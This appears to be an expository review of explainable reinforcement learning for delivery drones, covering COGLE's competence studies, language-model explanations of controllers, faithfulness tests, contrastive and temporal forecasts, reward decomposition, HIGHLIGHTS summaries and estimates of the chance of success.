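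A drone's competence is the range of conditions in which it can be expected to succeed. Stefik and colleagues determined competences by experimenting with counterfactuals, versions of a mission with something changed. In the hypothetical case, an engineer could run both drones on the mission, then remove the ridge from the terrain and run them again. If Drone 2 now does as well as Drone 1, the ridge caused the gap. If Drone 2 is still worse, something else must be the cause, perhaps how it drops the package. A competence should hold on more than one map, so the engineer would repeat the comparison on other missions.

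This approach avoids the main weakness of the surrogate by testing the drones themselves and answering a less ambitious question. "Drone 2 can't find a route around high ground" describes what the aircraft can do without explaining what its network computes. That is probably enough for somebody who has to choose an aircraft.

A list of separate competences can still mislead when conditions interact. Drone 2 might cope with a ridge in calm air and with a headwind over flat ground but fail when it faces both. In an experiment that changed one condition at a time, starting from an easy mission, it would pass both tests, and both competences would go on the list. The operator would then send it over a windy ridge with unjustified confidence.

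The map shows the operator where a risk is. An operator can't tell from a sentence about high ground which of several peaks is dangerous, and a flight plan drawn as a line can pass over a risk without drawing attention to it. Highlighting the place on the map ties a word like "blocked" to a location the operator can inspect.

### Choosing the better of two drones

Stefik and colleagues tested whether the explanations taught people to predict which drone would perform better. They call the experiment a model induction study, meaning users had to build their own understanding of the drones from examples. For each mission, users chose between the two drones and then saw the explanation. If the explanations worked, users should have become better at choosing by themselves.

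The explanations had only a small effect on what people could work out about the drones. This is a more demanding measure than a satisfaction rating, which records whether people liked the display. The result is also directly relevant to DARPA's scenario of a review after each mission, which COGLE's study resembled.

Gunning and Aha reported in 2019 that PARC planned to evaluate COGLE with drone operators and analysts. But the abstract of the final article describes the effect as small without giving a figure, and refers to the participants only as "users", so the result can't count as evidence about trained operators. They might learn more from the same explanations because they already understand terrain and fuel, or less because they already choose well.

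Stefik and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the task, which they call combinatorial. A mission's outcome depends on many factors that combine in different ways. If five conditions matter and each is either present or absent, there are 32 kinds of mission, so someone who practises on 20 missions misses at least 12 kinds. A clear explanation of the last mission may concern a combination that never comes up again. To benefit from the explanation, the user has to extract a general competence, remember it, and weigh it against several others on a map that looks different.

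The researchers concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision. The user could then compare the two plans with the reasons and risks in view, instead of having to remember them from earlier missions. The proposal is plausible and suits the technology, since a simulator can produce both flight plans before either drone takes off. But the researchers reached it in hindsight, and the small effect of explanations given after the decision does not show that giving them earlier would work better.

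Moving the explanation would also change what the experiment measures. A user who picks the right drone with the explanation on the screen may have weighed the risks or just accepted whichever drone the text favoured. To separate the two, researchers would need to include missions in which the system favours the wrong drone and count how often users overrule it. They would also need to include missions that neither drone should fly, because users who have only ever chosen the better of two drones have had no practice in rejecting both.

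## Language models as translators of controller behaviour

COGLE's researchers concluded that operators need explanations before they choose a drone. A system that does this must explain every plan it proposes, including plans for missions that no engineer has seen. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can produce that much text. It can also turn a list of readings into ordinary English without templates.

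The controller that flies the aircraft is a separate network from the language model. The language model describes the controller using what an engineer supplies, which may be a log of past flights, a surrogate such as a decision tree, or a set of tools that run calculations on the controller and the simulator.

Suppose that the ridge drone's network responds only to the headwind. A language model receives a log entry that lists the ridge, the headwind, the open valley and the left turn. It may well write "It turned because the ridge blocked the way", since aircraft in ordinary writing turn away from mountains. The operator knows all the words and can see the ridge on the map, but the stated reason is false. Researchers use the term hallucination for false statements that a language model presents as fact. An operator can catch some of these by checking the map, such as a mention of a ridge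 that isn't there, but the map can't reveal that the stated reason for a turn is false.

### Summaries written from logs

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, describe SySLLM, a system that summarises a controller's general behaviour from raw trajectories, the step-by-step records of what it observed and did. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays a number of episodes, 50 in the simpler games.
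2. Hand-written rules turn each observation and action into a phrase, such as "move forward".
3. The language model receives these phrases, the rewards and a description of the task. If the record is too long to process at once, the system summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.
4. The model writes several candidate summaries. A second model converts each one into a vector, and the system picks the candidate whose distance from the average vector is the median. Candidates closer to the average tend to be too general, and those further away too specific.

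The last step removes summaries that differ from most of the others, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the candidates share. If nine out of ten wrongly give the ridge as the cause, the chosen one probably will too. The phrases also limit what a summary can contain. If the rules in step 2 leave out the wind, the language model can't identify it as the cause.

The tests covered seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava, and two in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. One MiniGrid agent chose its actions at random, which made it a good test of whether summaries would contain invented strategies. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the summary correctly described this agent's behaviour as unstructured.

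In that version's evaluation, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos, with three students assigned to each agent, and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half in both figures. One rejected claim was that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path", which neither a video nor a log shows, although a video can show the agent avoiding walls.

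These figures measure agreement between a language model and people who, like the model, had only watched the agent. If both had wrongly concluded that a ridge caused a turn, the model's point would still have counted as correct.

In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video of selected moments. Participants then had to watch three short videos and pick out the agent that a summary described. Text readers and video-summary viewers did not differ significantly in accuracy on any of the three questions, but text readers were significantly more confident on one. One participant wrote that the text had revealed the "strategies and code that the agent is using", although the language model had never received the agent's code. An operator who made the same mistake would treat a guess about the drone as information from its controller.

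### Explanations from a decision tree

A surrogate can narrow what the language model has to interpret. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The training algorithm, DAgger, lets the partly trained tree act, records what the controller would have done in the states the tree reaches, and adds these examples to the training data. To explain an action, the system traces the path through the tree to that action and puts the conditions along it into the language model's prompt. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) presented an earlier version of this method.

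For the ridge drone, the path might be "if the terrain ahead is higher than the aircraft, the headwind is above 8 m/s and the ground to the left is lower, turn left". Real paths can be much longer. One in the prompts has 32 conditions, most of them about rooms with no rubble or no rescuer. The language model still has to work out which conditions suggest a purpose.

The main tests used a simulated building with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the true reason for every action. "Search" agents explore every room before doing anything else, "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "Fixed" agents follow a set pattern and ignore both. The figures below for Search and Rescue come from ambiguous situations, in which both kinds of agent would make the same move now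 but different moves next.

| What GPT-4 received | Rescue strategy identified | Search strategy identified | Fixed strategy identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Samples of observations and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Current observation only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer, because rescuing is what one would expect in a rescue mission. It did this even though the log samples contained evidence of what the agents were doing, which makes the result a measured example of the ridge problem.

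The tree's explanations were less reliable about details. For Search agents heading towards a distant room, the kind of goal was right 75% of the time but the location only 25%. Zhang and colleagues also report far fewer hallucinations with the tree than with either alternative. Giving GPT-4 log samples sometimes produced more hallucinations than giving it no behavioural information, apparently because it made fewer specific claims when it had less information.

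The trees chose the same action as the original policy in 83% to 100% of cases in the rescue building, 78% in the video game Pacman and 75% in a third game. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the policy disagree. As with COGLE's surrogate, though, the tree can choose the same action as the policy for a different reason, and this rule can't detect that. If ridges and headwinds always occur together in the simulator, the tree may test for one while the policy responds to the other. DAgger would not help, because its extra examples come from the same simulator. The language model would then translate the tree correctly but give the operator a false explanation of the drone's behaviour.

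In one study, 29 participants, mainly university students, predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. They did significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on log samples, or the tree's conditions written out in full. The difference between the tree-based explanations and a human expert's was not significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. The size of the benefit is unclear because the main text and the appendix assign the reported effects to different comparisons.

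Participants were poor judges of the explanations. They did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on log samples, and some who chose the log-based ones admitted that they did not fit the agent's strategy. The errors participants marked were also not significantly related to the actual errors. Designers therefore can't rely on operators to notice false sentences.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose, much as people manage with a rough idea of what a pet is thinking. That standard is reasonable for someone sharing a kitchen with a robot, but an operator planning a flight over a ridge needs more accuracy.

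### Answers computed with tools

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model runs calculations on the controller before answering a question. The controller sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at chosen levels. GPT-4.1 performs five roles. A coordinator selects a calculation and its inputs, a coder writes a program if the calculation needs one, an evaluator checks the program against the request, a debugger helps repair it, and an explainer describes the result.

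One tool estimates how much each input contributed to the network's action. Another splits the action value into the separate parts of the reward:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_1(s,a) + Q^{\pi}_2(s,a) + \dots + Q^{\pi}_K(s,a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_k(s,a)$ is the action value that counts only the rewards from component $k$. For the ridge drone, the components would be deliveries, lost aircraft and flying time. The left turn scored 43 points more than the route over the crest, but that total explained little by itself. The left turn gains 15 points from extra deliveries and 30 from fewer lost aircraft, and loses 2 because the flight is longer. An explainer could accurately write that the valley is better mainly because fewer drones are lost there, but this would still not show what made the network turn.

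The third group of tools answers "what if" questions. A user can ask what would happen if the controller held a particular action for a while, behaved more boldly or cautiously, or followed a completely different rule. For changes of style, the system adjusts the original actions $a_t$ with a factor $\alpha$:

$$a'_t = a'_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a'_{t-1})$$

Suppose the drone's successive headings are 0°, 40° and 40° to the left. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0°, 20° and 30°. The system treats a request for "conservative" behaviour as a request for gradual changes like these, which makes sense for a pump. But an operator who asks for a more conservative flight past a ridge probably wants more clearance. A slower turn provides less, so the simulator would accurately predict the effects of a change the operator did not intend.

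In tests with 90 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of calculation 97.5% of the time when the prompt included examples, compared with 88.7% for the smallest model tested. It also extracted the inputs correctly every time, judged by the researchers' own definitions of words such as "conservative". For requests that required a new control rule, the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures.

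These results show that the system usually runs the calculation its designers intended, but the final text could still be false because an explainer can misread a correct chart. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations by discussing examples and did not test them with users.

Tools still offer better protection against the false sentence about the ridge than logs or trees do. The tool that measures contributions works on the controller's own network, so it should give the ridge a value close to zero if the network responds only to wind. The operator could then see that the value is inconsistent with the text. However, the "what if" tools change the controller's actions, not the situation it faces, so they can't show whether it would have turned without the ridge, which is the most direct test of the explanation. Adding a tool that changes the situation should be fairly easy wherever engineers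 already have a simulator.

### Testing a fluent sentence

One way to judge an explanation is to see whether an outside person or program can use it to predict the controller's behaviour on related inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to explain their own behaviour, calls this property simulatability. For a drone, the predictor would receive only the explanation and a description of a new flight.

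The choice of test flights greatly affects how accurate a predictor appears. Suppose the drone turns only for strong headwinds, but a predictor believes it turns for ridges. If 45 test flights have both a ridge and a strong headwind, 45 have neither, and 10 have a ridge in calm air, the predictor will be right on 90 of the 100 flights. If the test instead has 25 flights for each of the four combinations of ridge and headwind, the same predictor will be right on only 50.

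The test also needs a baseline, because prior knowledge of how such machines usually behave may be enough to predict their moves. In the ambiguous Rescue situations, GPT-4 predicted 80% of next moves correctly after writing an explanation from the current observation alone, compared with 30% for Search agents. Predictions can also be correct for the wrong reason. For the Fixed agents, GPT-4 used log samples to predict 65% of moves correctly, mostly by picking up a north-south pattern, but it never identified why an agent moved as it did.

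A more direct test changes a feature and checks whether the action changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a training signal for language models that explain their own decisions. It records whether each factor influences the decision and whether the explanation mentions it, and it rewards the model when the two records agree. The same comparison works for a separate controller. Applied to "It turned because the ridge blocked the way", it could give these results:

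| Change to the simulated flight | Does the drone still turn? | Does the factor influence the turn? | Does the sentence mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the ridge | yes | no | yes |
| Remove the headwind | no | yes | no |
| Raise the charge from 35% to 70% | yes | no | no |

Only the battery passes. The sentence mentions a factor that made no difference and omits the one that did. But changing one factor at a time can miss a cause if another would produce the same behaviour. Suppose another drone turns for either a ridge or a strong headwind. When both are present, removing just one leaves the turn in place and neither seems to matter, so the engineer also has to remove both together.

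For robots that write out their reasons before acting, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which one can judge from observed reasoning and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the written reasons help cause the action. To test mechanistic faithfulness, engineers have to alter the reasons and observe what the robot does. This test doesn't work for a separate translator, which writes its sentence outside the controller, because altering that sentence can't affect the controller's actions. Engineers have to alter the controller's inputs or internal activity instead.

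Comparing an explanation with an expert's answer takes less work than any of these tests, but it can be misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model to make decisions and state the type of intervention involved. Training raised the agreement between its stated types and the correct labels from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but measurements inside the model did not show that the explanations reflected its internal reasoning. An expert might label terrain as the proper reason for the ridge drone to turn left. A translator trained to match that label would give the ridge as the reason more often, even for a network whose decisions don't depend on ridges.

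### When the drone asks the operator

Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, built a drone planner that uses a method called MINT. When the planner can't determine from its camera something that may affect the route, such as whether smoke is safe to fly through, it can ask the operator a yes-or-no question.

For each possible answer to a question, MINT works out the route the drone would take. If the routes are nearly the same and use nearly the same amount of charge, it doesn't ask. Suppose there is fog in the valley beside the ridge. The valley route would use 20% of a full charge and the crest route 22%, but the drone should still ask whether the valley is passable because the routes are very different. If it is only going to a landing site on the near side of the fog, it can carry on without asking.

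When several questions are possible, a language model chooses the one expected to remove the most uncertainty:

$$q^{*} = \arg\max_q \left(H(\mathcal{T}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\mathcal{T}\mid y)\big]\right)$$

$H(\mathcal{T})$ is the planner's current uncertainty, and $y$ is the operator's answer. For example, if the medicine is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If two of the boxes are red, "Is it in a red box?" leaves 1 bit whatever the answer. "Is it in the box by the door?" leaves about 1.2 bits on average, so it is a worse question.

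Fang and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated warehouse fire, where smoke and a closed room created uncertainty.

| Planner | Missions completed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 77% | 0 |
| Asks about every uncertainty | 100% | 2.0 |
| MINT | 100% | 1.4 |

The paper also reports 20 trials with a real quadrotor that had to find the right box of medicine. The success rate was 100% when the planner could ask the operator questions and 35% when it couldn't. Only the operator knew which box was right, so a planner that couldn't ask had to guess. The experiments do not show what happens when the operator gives a wrong answer. The paper describes the conversation as natural for operators but reports no measurements of this.

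The planner used a conventional route-finding algorithm, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues suggest that a learned controller could use its action values to decide which uncertainties matter. For the ridge drone, a question would then be worth asking if the answer changed which action had the highest value. The policy would also need an input that the answer could change. Without one, the drone would fly the same route whatever answer it received about the fog.

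The questions give the machine information but do not by themselves explain its behaviour. An operator who hears "Is the smoke ahead safe to fly through?" learns that the smoke may affect the route, but not which route the drone will take after a "yes", or why. The operator and the drone may also interpret the answer differently. The operator may say "yes" because the smoke isn't toxic, and the planner will then mark the area as passable even if the drone's camera can't see through it. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the operator has no evidence of how the drone understood the answer. If the drone replied "I'll fly through the smoke, without the camera", the operator could still correct it before it reached the smoke.

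## Conveying what the controller will do next and when it will fail

The reply "I'll fly through the smoke, without the camera" gives no reason for the route, but it is a forecast that the operator hears in time to object. Software can forecast several things about a controller, and an operator can easily mistake one for another.

### Four forecasts for one flight

The simplest forecast shows the next action, such as "left turn", which software gets by passing the current readings to the policy. A path forecast shows where the drone will be over the next few minutes, which also requires predicting how wind, terrain and other aircraft will change the readings. A third forecast describes the later events that gave the left turn a high learned value in training. A fourth gives the chance of success, which is the share of similar flights that will end in a delivery.

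Suppose the ridge drone's display gives all four, and a helicopter then enters the valley.

| Forecast | On the display | What happens | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | left turn | the drone turns left | yes |
| Path | through the valley | the drone avoids the helicopter and goes around the north end of the ridge | no |
| Outcome favoured by the learned values | delivery after 8 minutes, with a tailwind in the valley | delivery after 14 minutes, with no tailwind | no |
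| Chance of success | 95% | of 100 flights from this position, 95 end in a delivery | yes |

The forecast of an eight-minute delivery was wrong about the flight, but it may still describe the controller accurately. If the training simulator always had a tailwind in the valley, the left turn's high score was partly due to that wind. An engineer would want to know this, but the forecast would only mislead an operator waiting for the delivery.

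A forecast can also get the path right but overstate the chance of success. If the battery has aged since the engineers built the simulator, the drone may follow the line on the map exactly until it runs out of power. Operators can't detect that error from a single flight, because a 95% chance of success allows for some losses.

### Comparing the consequences of two routes

An operator who expected the drone to fly straight on wants a forecast for that route too. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes simulating both the controller's policy and the alternative the operator had in mind, called the foil, then describing the differences using named concepts and outcomes. The simulation needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Classifiers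 label the simulated states with concepts, and other labels describe outcomes, such as "at the goal" or "in a trap", and flag each as good or bad.

The difficult step is turning the foil into something a simulator can run. "Why not straight on?" names one action, but a whole flight needs an action in every state. van der Waa and colleagues therefore keep the controller's learned values $Q_t$ and add a bonus $Q_I$ for the actions in the operator's question:

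$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The simulated drone then picks the action with the highest $Q_f$. It chooses the foil action $a_f$ over the learned action $a_t$ only if the bonus exceeds the difference between their learned values, $Q_t(s,a_t) - Q_t(s,a_f)$. At the ridge, the left turn scored 73 and ten seconds of straight flight scored 70, so a bonus of just over 3 points keeps the drone on its heading for the first step. The paper's formula instead calculates the bonus from immediate rewards, and it subtracts them in an order that makes the bonus negative whenever the foil earns less, so an engineer should use the difference in learned values instead.

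The bonus fades as the simulated drone moves away from where the question arose. Its weight is $w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the drone's distance from that point and $\sigma$ sets how far the bonus extends. With $\sigma$ at 1,000 m, the weight at the ridge, 1,500 m away, is only about 0.11, so the simulated drone would probably turn away before the crest, and the comparison would not address the operator's question. With $\sigma$ at 3,000 m, the weight there is 0.78. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer a fading bonus to forcing the drone along a fixed route, because the simulated drone still chooses actions in its usual way.

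Suppose the software now runs 100 rollouts of each route and counts the named consequences.

| Named consequence | Left turn, then the valley | Straight on, over the crest |
|---|---|---|
| "delivery" | 95 | 80 |
| "lost aircraft" | 5 | 20 |
| "climb into a strong headwind" | 3 | 92 |
| "less than 10% charge on arrival" | 8 | 24 |
| "more than 11 minutes in flight" | 81 | 12 |

A display could summarise this as "The valley takes about two minutes longer, but 15 more flights in 100 end in a delivery". The operator can weigh that against how urgent the load is, but could not do the same with a difference of 43 points.

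However, van der Waa and colleagues describe building the explanation from the most probable run, which takes the likeliest next state at every step. On either route, that run ends in a delivery. An explanation listing only the consequences that differ would therefore include the valley's slower flight and shelter from the wind but omit the extra losses. The most probable run may also be very unlikely. A 12-minute flight has 72 ten-second steps, and if the likeliest next state has a probability of 0.9 at each step, the whole run has a probability of about 0.05%. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a Markov chain, which keeps the alternatives and their probabilities, could replace the single run.

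In a pilot survey, 82 participants saw pairs of example explanations for a small grid world with traps and a monster. They tended to prefer explanations that covered a whole policy and gave plenty of information. The best single action was usually obvious in that grid, so explanations of one action may have seemed trivial. The survey did not measure whether participants could predict what the agent would do.

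There is also evidence against showing only the differences. In a user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive explanations of a policy with complete ones. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were larger. Contrastive explanations take effort to read because the reader has to keep the other policy in mind. The ridge drone's table is short enough to read in full, so this favours showing both columns.

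The comparison also depends on how long the drone follows the alternative route. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) notes that an agent can easily return to its original policy after a deviation in some domains but not in others. An operator shown only the 3-point loss from ten seconds of straight flight might conclude that the crest is nearly as safe as the valley.

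### When each event is likely to happen

Counts at the end of a flight don't show when the drone is most at risk. An operator who knows that most losses over the crest happen between minutes 4 and 6 could watch the drone closely then, or decide beforehand when to call it back.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, give the probability of a named event at each future step:

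$$E_h^{\pi}(s,a) = P(\text{the event happens at step } h \mid \text{action } a \text{ in state } s, \text{ then policy } \pi)$$

They criticise the earlier method for focusing on the most likely trajectory and needing a fully known model of the environment, although van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned one. The newer predictor learns from recorded steps without a simulator. It learns a running total for each event, such as the expected number of losses up to each step, then subtracts each total from the next. If the total is 0.12 after minute 5 and 0.17 after minute 6, the chance of a loss in minute 6 is 5%.

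The test case was a taxi that had to collect and deliver a passenger on limited fuel. Each attempted move used one unit of fuel, and traffic held the taxi in place on one attempt in ten. With 10 units at the start, the forecast showed a pickup around steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off around steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it showed refuelling somewhere in steps 4 to 12 and a pickup only from about step 18. Anyone who compares the two forecasts can see that the policy switches from going straight to the passenger to refuelling first between 10 and 9 units. The forecast for 10 units also gave some probability to refuelling, because early traffic delays would make the taxi refuel.

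Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact probabilities, which they could calculate because the taxi world was small. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, and they conclude that the predictions were accurate for every action. But the largest error in the probability of failure, averaged over ten runs, was 0.17 for actions the policy chose and 0.34 for actions it did not choose. The predictor also mostly underestimated probabilities, because its estimates started at zero. In occasional states, an operator asking about a foil could therefore see a risk that is far too low, and would have no way to recognise those states. Ruggeri and colleagues expect people to find event probabilities easy to interpret, but their experiments tested only the predictions.

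### The outcomes behind a learned value

A rollout shows what would happen if the drone flew now, but not which future events made the left turn score well during training. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) recorded those events while the agent learned. They call the record a belief map and describe its contents as the agent's intended outcomes.

The map $H(s,a)$ holds one number for every combination of state and action, roughly how often the agent can expect to meet that combination later if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating action values, each new experience moves the old estimate a small step towards a new one. Yau and colleagues update the map at the same moment with the same step size $\alpha$:

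$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^{*}) - H(s,a)\big)$$

Here $1_{s,a}$ counts the present visit, $s'$ is the next state and $a^{*}$ is the action with the highest value there. If the values and the map both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results always gives exactly the learned value. For the ridge drone, a map that used events in place of states would hold 0.95 deliveries, 0.05 lost aircraft and 12 minutes in flight, which gives

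$$0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 200 - 12 \times 1 = 73$$

Different outcomes can produce the same value, so the outcomes can't be worked out from the value alone. A left turn that leads to 0.94 deliveries, 0.06 losses and 9 minutes in flight is also worth 94 − 12 − 9 = 73. Yau and colleagues prove the general point with a small set of states in which two routes each earn 2 points, so the value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent will take. They conclude that general methods can't recover intended outcomes after training, and that engineers must collect the information during training.

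Their proof shows only that one value doesn't identify one future. An engineer with all the action values and an accurate simulator can work out the drone's route by following the highest-valued action from state to state, unless actions tie for the highest value. But this shows what the drone will do in the simulator, which may not be what the values reflect.

Yau and colleagues found such a difference between an agent's belief map and its rollouts in blackjack. They trained one agent on a small, fixed set of stored experiences, and it learned to stop taking cards too early. Its belief map gave too much weight to going bust after another card. Simulated games would have shown that the agent stopped early, but not that its values exaggerated the risk. Similarly, a drone trained on too many crashes at one badly modelled ridge might avoid all ridges, and its map would contain far more crashes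 than its rollouts. A mismatch can also come from biases in the learning algorithm or from other agents that behave differently from the ones in training.

The map doesn't separate intended outcomes from those that were only expected, so "intended" is too strong a word for everything in it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it under another action would have made that action just as good as the chosen one. If the crest route were guaranteed to deliver as often as the valley route, it would score 95 − 10 − 10 = 75, slightly more than the left turn, so delivery passes the test. If the crest route were instead guaranteed to take 12 minutes, it would score only 28, so the long flight was expected but not intended.

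The consistency guarantee holds only for values stored in a table. A neural network starts from random weights, so its map and its values differ at the start and may never match exactly. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to misread an agent's intention and then make harmful corrections.

These maps can also become too large. The map for a pole-balancing task covered 162 states, but one for a drone with six readings of ten levels each would have to cover a million. Yau and colleagues suggest recording expected concepts instead of states, so that a chess program's map might contain "pinned piece". A drone's map could likewise contain "low battery" and "ridge ahead", but any errors in the concept classifiers would carry over into the map.

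### Splitting a value into named parts

Reward decomposition, which split the valley route's 43-point advantage into deliveries, lost aircraft and time, gives a coarser answer that fits on a small screen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues train the controller to learn a separate action value $Q_c$ for each part $c$ of the reward. The controller then chooses the action whose values have the highest sum.

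The parts are meaningful only if they all describe the same future behaviour. After each step, the algorithm finds the next action with the highest total value, $a^{+}$, and moves every part towards the same continuation:

$$Q_c(s,a) \;\text{ moves towards }\; r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

An older algorithm calculated each part's score as if the next action would be the best one for that part alone. For the drone, the time score might be based on a fast flight over the crest and the loss score on a slow one through the valley, so no single flight could achieve their sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a grid world with gold and treasure, where an agent trained with the older algorithm stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its "gold" score was calculated as if it would go back for the gold, and its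 "treasure" score as if it would also take the treasure.

A reward with ten or more parts would overwhelm a reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the ridge example, the only disadvantage is 2 points of flying time. The 30 points for fewer lost aircraft are enough to outweigh it, so the display would show "fewer lost aircraft, despite a longer flight" and omit the deliveries. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes showing non-experts the parts as bars.

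This kind of explanation is more closely tied to the controller than a surrogate is, because when the controller picks the action with the highest total, the parts add up to the number that decided the choice. In a simulated lunar landing, the parts showed that the controller's choice near the landing pad depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra points that designers add to guide training, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. An operator told "it fired the engine to avoid a crash" would have been given a plausible but false reason.

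However, the parts are poor forecasts of risk. Thirty points for fewer lost aircraft means 15 fewer losses per 100 flights only because each loss deducts 200 points. If the designer raised the penalty to 400, the bar would double in length even if every flight stayed the same. An operator deciding whether to send the drone needs to know the difference in losses, which is 15 per 100 flights.

### Choosing which moments to show

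An operator who has to decide where to use a controller needs to know how it behaves across many missions. Watching all of them would take too long, and most of the time nothing interesting happens. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore select short clips around the states where the choice of action matters most. They score the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

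$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose the ridge drone has three actions and these values during one flight.

| Moment | Left | Straight | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over flat ground | 78 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Ridge 1,500 m ahead | 73 | 70 | 66 | 7 |
| Ridge 100 m ahead | 64 | −200 | 58 | 264 |
| Final approach to the drop point | 60 | 97 | 55 | 42 |

If the summary had room for two clips, it would show the drone close to the ridge and on its final approach. The turn that puzzled the operator scores only 7, because the drone could still have turned later. The turn would appear only if the clip around the later moment started early enough to include it.

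In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games and kept the five highest-scoring moments. Each clip covered 40 steps and ended 10 steps after the important state, and the algorithm left at least 50 steps between clips. If the most important states are all alike, the summary may show five flights past the same ridge. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one, which leaves room for different moments, such as the final approach.

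In the user study, participants watched summaries of Ms. Pac-Man agents with different levels of skill and chose one to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to pick the better player after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after random clips or the first clips the agent produced, and they rated the HIGHLIGHTS clips as more helpful. The more varied clips of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved their choices further. Choosing an agent is close to what COGLE's users did with two drones, but it requires only a comparison, so a participant could pick the better player without knowing how often or in which situations it loses.

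The importance score depends on which actions are available, a weakness that Amir and Amir acknowledge. If the drone had a fourth action, "cut the motors", worth about −200 everywhere, flat ground would score 280 and the final approach 297. The moment closest to the ridge would still score 264 and would drop from first place to last.

A more serious problem for predicting failures is that the values come from the controller itself. If the drone never encountered a power line in training, it may give nearly equal values to flying under one and flying around it. The state would then score close to zero, and the summary would leave out the moment the operator should see. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clips chosen this way as representative of an agent's best performance, and argues for looking beyond the states with the largest value gaps.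 A summary meant to warn should also include flights that ended badly, which an engineer can find from the results without using the values.

Written summaries can describe weaknesses more directly. SySLLM, the language-model system that Admoni and colleagues compared with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, generated a summary in which one agent avoided moving obstacles well but sometimes took longer routes or made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together. That agent succeeded in all 500 test episodes. An operator who read the summary as a warning of failure would have been wrong, because it described awkward behaviour without estimating how often that behaviour ended in a collision.

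### Estimating the chance of success

In competence self-assessment, the system estimates its own chance of success before a mission. COGLE's competences described the range of conditions that a drone could handle, whereas a self-assessment gives a figure for one planned flight. The simplest version runs $K$ rollouts from the planned starting state and counts how many succeed:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of successful rollouts}}{K}$$

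For the ridge flight, this gives 95 out of 100. The operator has to know what counted as a success. Eight of the 95 deliveries arrived with less than 10% charge, and an operator who needs that reserve for the flight home should see 87%. A good display would let the operator set the condition for success and would then repeat the count.

The figure also has a margin of error, because another 100 rollouts would give a slightly different count. With 95 successes in 100, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, and with 950 in 1,000 it narrows to between 93% and 96%. Estimating the rate of rare disasters takes many more runs, because even if none of 100 rollouts ends in a crash, the true crash rate could still be around 3%.

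More rollouts reduce only this kind of error. If the simulator has no power lines, a million rollouts will produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number. An engineer has to compare the estimates with real flights to find out whether they are accurate. Of the flights with a forecast near 95%, about 95% should end in a delivery. If only 160 out of 200 do, the system is overconfident.

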